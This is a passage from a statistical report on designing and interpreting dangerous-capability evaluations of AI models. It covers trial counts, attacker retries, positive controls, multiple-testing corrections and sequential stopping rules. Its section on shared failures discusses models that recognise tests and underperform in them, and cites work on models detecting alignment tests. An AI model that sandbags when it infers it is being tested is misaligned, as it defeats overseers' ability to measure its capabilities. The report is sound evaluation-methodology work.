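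A good test needs many different tasks and several runs of each. Repeating one question adds little information about other questions. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgments of the same item by one model gave about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments. But repetition does show how consistently a model behaves on one task. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a task on which a leading model caused irreversible damage in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84% of the time.

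Reports should separate the number of prompts that produced a harmful response from the total number of harmful responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers could not work out how often a user would receive a harmful response.

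An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the previous answer, has run one trial. A second trial must start again without using anything learned in the first. Kaur warns that evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each prompt as a separate trial.

The upper bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two popular suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison is only partly relevant to catastrophic misuse. Real attacks might be closer to the test prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, shows that the number of tests required to certify a model in several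 environments at once depends on how spread out the environments are.

### Attackers who can keep trying

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker who makes N attempts has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of succeeding at least once. If p equals the 95% upper bound from n clean trials, an attacker who makes n attempts has a 95% chance of success. To lower that chance to 5%, testers need about 58 clean trials for each attempt the attacker can make, which is manageable for one attempt but not for thousands.

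The AI security company Irregular proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. In one test in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a model exploited a cryptographic mistake in only 1.7% of runs. But each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. Another test involved moving through a network and allowed much longer runs. Its success rate was 4.16% and its average cost per success was $965, and many criminals could afford either amount.

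If the model never succeeds, Irregular recommends reporting how much the tester spent before giving up. By the rule of three, if that total is S dollars, the 95% lower bound on the expected cost per success is about S/3. Giving up after $10,000 suggests that a success would cost at least about $3,300 on average, while giving up after $2 suggests a minimum of only about 67 cents. These bounds assume that an attacker pays the same prices and uses the model as well as the tester did.

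Cost matters less when a failed attempt has serious consequences. A state agency attacking a closely watched system may alert the defenders on its first try, so the chance of success in the first few attempts is more useful to know.

An average success rate can also mislead if some targets are much easier than others. Suppose the average is 1% per attempt. If every target has that rate, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of breaking into a given target. If 1% of targets always fall and the rest never do, 100 attempts on each target still break into only 1% of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this variation for harmful requests and finds that, over many attempts, the success rate depends mainly on how many requests have a per-attempt rate close to zero. Testers therefore need to report results for each task as well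 as the average.

### Detection rates and positive controls

A large test provides little evidence if dangerous and safe models get similar results. In the sharp test from earlier sections, where dangerous models succeed 90% of the time and safe models 10%, one clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Kaur calculates that getting the same evidence about a harm rate of 0.1% from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers.

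Now suppose the team also succeeds with 85% of models below the threshold, perhaps because the task is too easy. Five independent clean results would have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one clean result from the sharp test. If both rates were 90%, no number of clean results would provide any evidence. Readers can't tell these tests apart if a report gives only the success rate on dangerous models.

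Testers measure the detection rate by running the same procedure on a positive control, such as a model fine-tuned to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. Without that figure, readers can't judge whether a clean result means that the model lacks the capability or that the test missed it.

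A few runs on the control are not enough to establish the detection rate. If the test detects the capability in ten out of ten runs, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 74%. At that rate, a clean result from a test with a 10% success rate on safe models would have a ratio of 0.29, which is much weaker evidence than a ratio of 1/9. The success rate on safe models is harder to measure because the tester needs a model known to be below the threshold. Kaur suggests using an upper bound where no good estimate exists. Assuming the rate is zero would make a clean result look stronger than it is.

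### Failures that affect every test

A positive control may behave differently from the model under test. If the new model recognises tests and underperforms in them, but the control does not, the measured detection rate will be too high. A similar problem can arise when every team uses the same inadequate software to elicit capabilities.

Let f be the probability that, for a model above the threshold, some shared problem makes every test come out clean. If there is no such problem, each test independently misses the capability with probability m. The chance of k clean results from a model above the threshold is then

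f + (1 − f)m^k.

The chance of k clean results from a model above the threshold is always at least f. The likelihood ratio divides this by the chance of k clean results from a model below the threshold, which is at most 1, so the ratio is also at least f. The next table applies this bound to the sharp test.

| Clean results | f = 0 | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
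| 2 | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.073 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.0014 | 0.015 | 0.070 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.017 | 0.085 | 0.17 |

With a 5% chance (f) that the tests share a failure, the third clean result adds almost nothing. By the fifth, the evidence for safety has weakened, because a model below the threshold should occasionally succeed by luck, and an unbroken run of clean results begins to suggest a shared failure. With L at 100 and even prior odds, the bar is 0.01, so a developer who thinks f is 1% or more can't release the model however many of these tests it passes.

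Kaur reaches a similar conclusion using information theory. If a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can reveal no more about the model than that strategy allows.

The size of f is largely a matter of judgment. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can't establish upper limits on capability because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With better software around the same model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Models also seem to be getting better at recognising tests. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) report that recent models are increasingly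 able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake.

Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is compatible with the upper bounds at the start of this section, which limit the success rate only under the methods the testers used. For misuse, testers need to be better than the likely attackers at bringing out a model's abilities, but they don't need to find everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, especially if testers, unlike attackers, can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. They consider it much harder when the attackers are states, and doubt that this approach would work for a misaligned model acting on its own.

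Using tests that fail for different reasons can lower the floor. For example, one set of tests might rely on expert prompting and another on fine-tuning. If each set has a 10% chance of a failure shared by all its tests, and the two failures are independent, the floor for both sets together is 1%. But the failures would not be independent if the model could hide its ability from both sets.

### What trials with people add

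In a human uplift trial, such as the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, researchers randomly assign people to two groups, one with a model and one without. A trial can therefore measure how much the model adds to what people could already do with a search engine, and it accounts for users who ask bad questions or fail to notice wrong answers.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition in which the model works alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* shows why this is useful. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best out of the models, and an attacker with more practice might get more out of them.

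The number of participants needed depends heavily on how many would succeed without the model. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, each arm needs approximately

8.6 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

people, where a is the success rate without the model and b the rate with it. For the rates of 18.8% and 40.4% that Hong and colleagues expected, the formula gives 72 people per arm, close to the 75 or so they calculated. Detecting a doubling from the 6.6% that the internet-only group actually achieved would take about 350 people per arm.

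The shortfall in power makes the trial's non-significant result weaker evidence. With 90% power, the result would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.11, as good as a clean result from the sharp test. The trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which gives a ratio of 0.67. It had 73% power to detect a tripling, which gives a ratio of 0.28.

Finer measurements can recover some of the lost information. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Together, these results suggest that AI gave some help, which the headline result alone would not show.

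Guidance conflicts on how strict the statistics should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the usual 5% but want at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If the claim is that a model helps attackers, the 0.5% level makes a false release more likely unless the trial is much larger. In the example of a doubling from 6.6%, the stricter level would raise the required trial size from 350 people per arm to about 600.

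Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers set the largest acceptable effect in advance and call the model acceptable only if the data rule out anything larger. The strict significance level then limits false releases. The conclusion still depends on the limit chosen. Hong and colleagues' trial can't rule out a doubling, but it is evidence against the fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example.

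Large trials are also slow and expensive. A member of Hong's team, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), puts the cost at $1.9 million and says four people worked on the trial for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The team member suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release. This would work only if developers can tighten safeguards on models they have already released, so it offers little protection when the weights are public.

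A null result can become outdated quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) reanalysed the trial's records. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right DNA fragments for the cloning task, but only 12 completed it, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to have held them back. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, so the 12 successes were 41% of those who could have succeeded. The models in the trial had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

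Comparing a new model with an older one may suit a fast-moving field better. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task was not dangerous, but a developer could use the same design for biology or cyber security. Such a trial would measure only how much more the new model helps than the old one, so the developer would still need to know how much the old one helped.

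## What changes when many evaluations are run at once?

Suppose a developer tests a model in 20 domains and withholds it if any test raises an alarm. Each test raises a false alarm for 5% of the models below the threshold in its domain. If the errors are independent, a model below every threshold has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The extra tests cause many false pauses but no extra false releases, because a model that is dangerous in one domain still has to get past the test for that domain.

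Now suppose the developer has 20 tests for a single domain and releases the model if any one of them clears it. If each test wrongly clears 5% of dangerous models, the same arithmetic gives a 64% chance of a false release. The US drug regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) makes the same distinction between trials that succeed if a drug improves any one of several outcomes and trials that succeed only if it improves all of them. Only the first kind needs a correction to stop ineffective drugs from passing.

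### Clearing every domain

A cautious developer can presume that a model is dangerous in every domain and release it only if it passes a separate test in each one. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, illustrates it with upholstery fabric, which has to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property separately, allowing a 5% chance of passing a fabric that does not meet the standard, and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. A fabric that burns too easily has at most a 5% chance of passing the fire test, and the other eight tests cannot raise its chance of being accepted above that.

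The same proof holds whether a model is tested in 20 domains or 200, and however the tests are correlated. It assumes that each test has a false-release rate of at most 5%, which may not be true if the model hides its ability.

The rule's weakness is false pauses. If each test clears 90% of the models that are below the threshold in its domain, and the errors are independent, only 12% of models that are safe in every domain will pass all 20 tests. Clearing 80% of them would require each test to clear 98.9%, which takes roughly 80% more trials per domain by the usual normal approximation. A developer could instead reduce false pauses by loosening each test, but the FDA rejects that approach for drugs that have to work on several outcomes, even if the significance level for each outcome would rise only from 5% to 6% or 7%.

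Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated what happens when a developer presumes safety instead. They set a limit on how much worse an upgraded model could perform than the old one on any of several groups of tasks. The simulated upgrade exceeded the limit in one group and did well in the others. A rule of releasing the upgrade unless tests showed statistically significant harm released it 92.7% of the time with one group and 99.7% with 32, because correcting for more groups made harm harder to detect. The intersection-union rule released it 2.9% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. The upgrade exceeded the limit by only a tenth, so a larger violation would have been easier to detect.

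The strict rule was also hard to satisfy. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on small neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, it rejected every proposed upgrade, although the upgrades were slightly more accurate on average than the old model. Each digit had only 35 to 37 test examples, too few to show that nothing had got worse.

### Four corrections applied to the same results

The standard corrections were designed for researchers who worry about false discoveries. In the invented results below, the developer presumes that the model is below the threshold in all five domains. The p-value is the chance that a model at the threshold would produce a result at least as alarming. A domain triggers an alarm if its p-value is low enough. Without correction, the limit is 0.05.

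| Domain | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | False discovery rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Cyber | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Chemical | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| AI research | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Radiological | 0.600 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Number of alarms | 4 without correction | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, here five, so a p-value has to be at most 0.01 to count as significant, and only the biology result meets that threshold. The correction keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are correlated.

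Holm's method gives the same guarantee but can detect more. The developer sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/5. If it is small enough, the developer compares the next with 5%/4, then 5%/3, and so on until one is too large. Biology and cyber pass, but chemical does not, so the method stops there. The limit can rise after the first step because, if the biology alarm is real, a false alarm could occur in only the other four domains.

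Simes's method tests only whether the model is above the threshold in at least one domain. The developer multiplies each p-value by five and divides the result by the p-value's rank, which gives 0.040, 0.030, 0.045, 0.056 and 0.600. The smallest, 0.030, is the p-value for the whole set. It is below 0.05, so the developer concludes that the model is above the threshold in at least one domain, but the test does not identify which. If the tests are independent, a model at or below the threshold in every domain has at most a 5% chance of a false pause.

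Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the average share of alarms that are false. The developer starts with the largest p-value and works down until one is within its limit, then flags that domain and all those with smaller p-values. Here the developer would flag chemical, cyber and biology. In a real heart-attack trial with 15 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction gave three significant differences, and this method added a fourth, a reduction in deaths.

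All these methods limit false alarms, and therefore false pauses, but they do not limit the chance of missing a danger. To protect against false releases, the developer would have to presume instead that the model is dangerous and calculate how often a dangerous model would produce a result at least as reassuring as the one observed.

### How a correction can let dangerous models through

Suppose each of 20 tests detects 90% of dangerous models with a 5% false alarm rate. A Bonferroni correction lowers the permitted false alarm rate to 0.25% per test, which reduces each test's detection rate to 55% under the normal approximation. The table compares three rules, assuming independent errors. A false pause means withholding a model that is below the threshold in all 20 domains, and a false release means releasing a model that is above it in exactly one.

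| Rule | False-pause rate | False-release rate |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold after any alarm, no correction | 64% | 4% |
| Withhold after any alarm, Bonferroni | 5% | 43% |
| Release only if all 20 domains are cleared | 88% | 0.7% |

The third rule uses the clearing tests described earlier, which pass 5% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. Much of the low false-release rate under both the first and third rules is due to luck, because a false alarm in another domain often blocks the dangerous model's release. If the developer investigates and dismisses those false alarms, the false-release rates rise to 10% for the first rule and 5% for the third.

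On the table's figures, Bonferroni has a lower expected cost than no correction only if L times the prior odds is below about 1.5. With L = 100, the developer would have to believe before testing that the chance the model is dangerous is below about 1.5%. Benda, a statistician at Germany's medicines regulator, calls such adjustments "counterproductive" when many tests serve to flag potential risks (*Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, 2017). The same objection applies to Gupta and colleagues' correction in the Amazon study.

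Limiting the average share of false alarms makes sense for screening. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of searching many chemicals for possible drugs, where a few false leads are acceptable because later tests will eliminate them. A release decision has no later test to eliminate its errors. If a developer clears 20 domains and one clearance is wrong, only 5% of the clearances are errors, but the model is still dangerous. A 5% limit on the average share of errors would permit one such mistake in every release.

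With the presumption reversed, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure clears all 20 domains only if every p-value is at most 0.05. This is the same condition as the intersection-union rule, so the procedure is stricter here than its guarantee implies. The weaker guarantee matters more if the developer decides on each domain separately, for example by removing the biology safeguards as soon as biology is cleared.

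### Correlated tests

Tests that make the same mistakes behave like a smaller number of tests. If the 20 tests were really four groups of five identical tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 64% to 19%, and the chance of clearing a safe model on all 20 would rise from 12% to 66%. The Bonferroni correction would still keep the chance of any false alarm within 5%, but it would be stricter than necessary and so miss more dangers.

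Test scores can be correlated even when the tests don't share mistakes. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants, reports that 13 of the 15 pairs among six established benchmarks were significantly correlated across 16 models after Holm's correction. This may be because more capable models do better on all six. To find out whether two dangerous capability evaluations make the same mistakes, a developer would need to compare their results on models whose true capability is known, such as positive controls.

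### Unequal costs

A false release may do far more harm in biology than in cyber. The FDA allows unequal shares in a Bonferroni correction, such as 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total error limit, if the company running the trial fixes them in advance. Under the intersection-union rule, a developer can give each domain its own false-release limit without dividing up a total.

Suppose a false release costs 1,000 units in biology and 100 in cyber, the prior odds are equal, and each extra clean trial reduces the false-release rate by the same factor in both domains. With limits of 0.5% for biology and 5% for cyber, the expected loss from a model above the threshold is 5 units in each domain, or 10 in total. If the developer instead splits the same number of trials evenly, the false-release rate is about 1.6% in each domain and the total rises to about 17. The domain with the higher cost ratio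 should therefore get more of the testing, and more still if its prior odds are also higher.

### Requiring several alarms

A developer could reduce false pauses by withholding a model only after, say, three alarms out of 20. With the uncorrected tests above, this cuts the false-pause rate from 64% to about 8%. But if each test covers a different domain, a model that is above the threshold in just one would be released 77% of the time, even though being harmless in chemistry does not make a model less dangerous in biology.

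Counting alarms works better when several tests measure the same ability. If a developer runs five independent tests and requires two alarms before pausing, the false-pause rate is 2%, compared with 23% if one alarm is enough. The two-alarm rule releases fewer than one dangerous model in 1,000. That figure depends heavily on independence, because a failure shared by all five tests would again set a minimum false-release rate.

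The two approaches can also be combined. The FDA describes a score for rheumatoid arthritis under which a patient counts as better only if two specific features and at least three of five others improve. A developer could similarly withhold a model after an alarm on any essential test, or after two alarms on tests that can substitute for one another.

Sometimes harm requires several skills at once. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) reports that attackers in the severe cyber incidents the company analysed had needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. Suppose a developer releases a model if tests show that it lacks any one of these skills. A model that has all three then has three chances to be wrongly cleared. If each is an independent 5% chance, the false-release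 rate is 14%, and a Bonferroni correction would protect against false releases rather than false pauses. The rule would also have to account for human attackers who can supply the skill the model lacks.

### Choosing which tests count

A developer that decides how to combine the results after seeing them can often justify either releasing the model or withholding it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in one cyber suite, 7 of 11 (64%) in another and all 22 medium and hard challenges in a third. In biology, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2-Codex beat the median expert at troubleshooting virology experiments but did worse on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, and it applied its stronger biological safeguards despite the mixed results.

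The choice of statistical method gives the developer more discretion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons, including no correction. In *ProactBench*, three of the six correlations between one new measure and the established benchmarks were significant with false discovery rate control, but none were with Holm's method.

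Developers can also search through versions of a model until one passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models that were all slightly worse than permitted. Releasing any candidate that passed an uncorrected test at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of simulations. Correcting for the number of candidates, by dividing the 5% by 100, reduced this to 3.0%. Real versions of a model resemble one another more than these independent candidates did, so searching would probably have a smaller effect. A developer can avoid the need for this correction by choosing one version on development data and testing only that version on new data.

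Pre-registration, which means recording the plan before seeing the results, limits this freedom. The plan should specify the tests, the model version, the limit for each domain, and how the results will be combined. It should also state what happens if a test breaks or the model fails. Zhang and colleagues keep the old model in use after a failure and treat any repaired version as a new attempt that needs new data. Repeated testing of an unchanged model needs separate rules.

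A plan cannot cover every danger, and a developer should not ignore an alarming result just because it came from an unplanned test. A sensible compromise is to let unplanned evidence delay a release but never justify one. This will delay some additional safe releases, but it removes the incentive to keep running tests until one is reassuring.

### Testing in stages

Running the most realistic test in every domain is often too expensive. The developer can start with a cheap, easy test and run the expensive one only if the model succeeds. This order works well because failing an easy test is much stronger evidence than succeeding at it, as Righetti describes in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024). In the first section's example, dangerous models succeed at the easy test 99% of the time and safe models 50% of the time, so a failure reduces the odds of danger by a factor of 50,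 while a success only about doubles them.

Suppose the developer runs the sharp test whenever the model succeeds on the easy test, and withholds the model only if it succeeds on both. If the errors are independent, this two-stage procedure compares with the sharp test alone as follows.

| | Sharp test alone | Easy test, then sharp test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared, per domain | 10% | 10.9% |
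| Safe models wrongly flagged, per domain | 10% | 5% |
| Safe models cleared in all 20 domains | 12% | 36% |
| Average number of sharp tests for a model safe in all 20 domains | 20 | 10 |

False clearances rise slightly because a dangerous model gets two chances to be cleared. The second test therefore has to be good at detecting danger. If the developer used the demanding test from the first section, which detects only 36% of dangerous models, it would clear the other 64%. A null result from a small laboratory trial is not enough to justify clearing a model after an alarming result on an easy test.

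The easy first test also has to bring out the model's full ability, because a model that fails it never takes the expensive second test. Barnett and Thiergart note that safety arguments often rely on the assumption that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it, and they want developers to state and justify that assumption. Running the second test on a random sample of the models that fail the first would help check the assumption.

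An easy first-stage test saves little work once models have improved so much that nearly every new one passes it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, succeeded on all 22 of Irregular's challenges in the third suite. At that point, developers need to have the expensive test ready. Righetti warns that companies may keep making their tests slightly harder until a model passes them all, and decision-makers may still consider the evidence too weak to justify a costly pause. He suggests agreeing in advance on a test that would justify one, such as a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus. Hong and colleagues' trial of this kind took more than a year, so a developer that waits for an alarm before planning one will have to make the release decision without its results.

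## When may testing stop?

A developer that can retest until it gets a pass will eventually release almost any model. If each test wrongly clears 5% of models above the threshold, such a model has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat, for example when a team looks for faults in the software or grading only after a model fails a test.

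Optional stopping means letting the results influence how long data collection goes on. Suppose a test has a 2.5% false-release rate when the developer checks the results only once, at the planned end. If the developer instead checks after each fifth of the trials and releases at the first significant result, the rate rises to about 7%. Running five separate tests and releasing if any one is significant would raise it to 12%. Repeated checks of one test raise the rate less because they share most of their data.

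Much of the harm from retesting until a model passes comes from ignoring the earlier results. Suppose the test clears 90% of models below the threshold and 5% of those above it. Four alarms followed by a pass are then about 450 times as probable from a model above the threshold as from one below, so the full record is strong evidence that the model is above it, despite the final pass. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) sets out the Bayesian view that the reason for stopping doesn't matter, because the conclusion depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the data. A developer who counts every result can therefore apply the expected-cost rule after each trial.

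### Why an early alarm is safer than an early pass

Stopping at the first alarm can add only false pauses, whereas stopping at the first pass can add only false releases, which is worse when L is large.

Suppose a model above the threshold succeeds on 10% of trials and one below it on 1%. The developer wants to release at most 0.1% of models above the threshold and hold back at most 10% of those below. The shortest fixed-length test that achieves this has 108 trials and allows up to two successes. A third success settles the outcome, so testers can stop there without changing either error rate. A model above the threshold reaches its third success after about 30 trials on average. But if testers also stopped and released any model with no successes in its first 30 trials, they would release 4.2% of models above the threshold, about 42 times the limit.

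### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that can stop after any trial in favour of either hypothesis. For simplicity, this section inverts the likelihood ratio used in earlier sections. Let R be the probability of all the results so far if the model is below the threshold, divided by their probability if it is above, so that a larger R favours release. The developer releases the model when R reaches an upper cutoff A, pauses when R falls to a lower cutoff B, and otherwise runs another trial.

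The cutoffs follow from the two error rates. Every sequence of results that ends in release is at least A times as probable from a model below the threshold as from one above it. Summing over these sequences shows that the chance of releasing a model below the threshold is at least A times the chance of releasing one above it. The targets for these two chances are 90% and 0.1%, so A can be at most 0.9/0.001 = 900. By the same reasoning, the chance of pausing a model below the threshold (10%) is at most B times the chance of pausing one above it (99.9%), so B is at least 0.1/0.999, or about 0.1. Wald's approximation uses these limits as the cutoffs.

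When the two success rates being compared are 1% and 10%, each failure multiplies R by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. Starting from 1, R reaches 900 after 72 straight failures. A success on the first trial lowers R to 0.1 and triggers a pause. A failure followed by a success leaves R at 0.11, which does not trigger a pause.

| Successes so far | Total failures needed for release | Pause if the latest success came after |
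|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 96 | 0 failures |
| 2 | 120 | 24 failures or fewer |
| 3 | 144 | 48 failures or fewer |

The test takes about 90 trials on average for a model below the threshold and 23 for one above it, compared with 108 for the fixed test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, with exact cutoffs, no test with the same error rates takes fewer trials on average at either success rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use Wald's method in their sequential test for dangerous capabilities, and report that it takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

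The approximate cutoffs don't quite guarantee the intended error rates. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that R usually jumps past a cutoff instead of landing on it. In this example, the false-pause rate is only about 4.5%, but the false-release rate is 0.101%, just over the 0.1% limit. Raising the upper cutoff to 1,000 guarantees that the false-release rate stays within the limit, and it raises the minimum number of failures needed for release by only one.

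The error rates hold only for the two success rates the developer named. A model that succeeds on 4% of trials would be released about 31% of the time. If 4% is already dangerous, the developer should use it as the "above" rate and accept a longer test.

### Planned looks at the results

Continuous checking is impractical when results arrive in batches, for instance because experts have to grade them. In group-sequential designs, evaluators check the data a few times as it accumulates and use a stricter standard for stopping to compensate. These designs are common in drug trials, where an independent committee often reviews the interim results.

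The table gives the boundaries for five equally spaced looks and a total false-release rate of 2.5%. Each boundary is the number of standard errors by which the model's measured success rate must be below the threshold before the developer may release the model. A single test at the end would require 1.96 standard errors.

| Share of trials completed | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Lan-DeMets | Error spent so far (Lan-DeMets) |
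|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 4.88 | 0.00005% |
| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.36 | 0.04% |
| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.68 | 0.38% |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 1.22% |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.03 | 2.50% |

Pocock's 1977 design uses the same boundary at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design suits a decision with a high L because it requires overwhelming evidence for early release. Its final standard is still close to that of an ordinary test. Both designs assume a schedule of looks fixed in advance (Hait, 2026, *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*).

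In 1983, Lan and DeMets replaced the fixed schedule with a function that says how much of the total error the developer may have used by each stage. The version in the table imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries. When a share t of the planned trials is complete, the error spent so far is

2 × [1 − Φ(2.24/√t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If a delay moves the second look to the halfway point, the developer calculates that it may have spent 0.15% by then and sets the boundary accordingly. It may change the timing of a look because graders are late, but not because the latest results look promising.

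These boundaries limit only false releases. The developer can add a more lenient boundary for alarms, and stopping at an alarm doesn't use up any of the allowed false-release error. The calculations rely on a normal approximation, which is poor when successes are rare. For such tests, developers should calculate the boundaries from exact binomial probabilities.

### Betting against the hypothesis of danger

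With anytime-valid methods, the developer needs no schedule and can check the results after every trial and stop for any reason, including a deadline or a lack of money, without exceeding the false-release limit. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains these methods using a betting game.

A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that the model is at or above the threshold, a success rate of 10% per trial. Each bet multiplies the bettor's money by 1.1 if the model fails and by 0.1 if it succeeds. At a success rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the game is fair. At a higher rate, the bettor loses money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence that the model is below the threshold.

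An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The bettor's money is an e-value whenever the bettor quits, and the sequence of amounts over time is called an e-process. To limit false releases to 5%, the developer releases the model only if the money reaches 1/0.05 = $20. Starting with 32 failures in a row is enough. If the model instead fails ten times and then succeeds once, the money rises to $2.59, then drops to $0.26, and it takes another 46 failures in a row to pass $20.

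The guarantee comes from an inequality Jean Ville published in 1939. No plan for when to quit can make a fair game profitable. Suppose the bettor starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20. If that happened more than 5% of the time with a model above the threshold, the average payout would be more than 0.05 × $20 = $1, which is impossible in a fair game. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that this works for any quitting plan because the bettor's money can never become negative. Without that limit, a gambler with unlimited credit could seem to beat a fair game by doubling the stake after every loss.

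The multipliers of 1.1 and 0.1 are the same as in Wald's test, so the bettor's money equals R. With L = 100 and even prior odds, the expected-cost rule releases a model when R reaches 100. If the assumed success rates are right, the rule will therefore release at most 1% of models above the threshold, however often the developer checks.

The bettor may use everything learned so far to change the size of the bet before each trial, but may not change it after seeing that trial's result. Choosing the bets well matters because, as *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns, a valid e-process can have no power at all. For example, someone who never bets keeps $1 forever and so never releases any model, safe or dangerous.

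### Audits that choose the next question

Testers who find a weakness usually want to investigate it, but doing so breaks the assumptions of a fixed test. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use e-processes to allow this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They study ordinary reliability, and define a failure mode as a group of at least 5% of inputs on which a system's average score is below a set standard. The auditor chooses each new group to test after seeing the earlier results.

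The method runs two tests side by side. The first starts from the hypothesis that the system has no failure modes and can reject it at any time. The second starts from the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set budget of observations. Rejecting the second hypothesis means the system passes the audit, which can't happen until the budget is used up.

Zhou and colleagues prove that, at least in audits of this kind, no valid method can avoid this wait before passing a system, even though it can raise an alarm early. Until the budget runs out, an auditor who is about to find a failure can have the same results as one who never will. A method that wrongly passes at most 5% of systems therefore can't pass more than 5% of good ones early.

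Their first experiment used 448 difficult science questions and simulated systems, some of which did badly in chemistry. The standard was 85% accuracy and the budget was 40 observations, though each audit could continue to 250. An auditor who already knew the weak area could detect the failure after about 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who had to find the weak area needed more observations, but still detected failures more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan.

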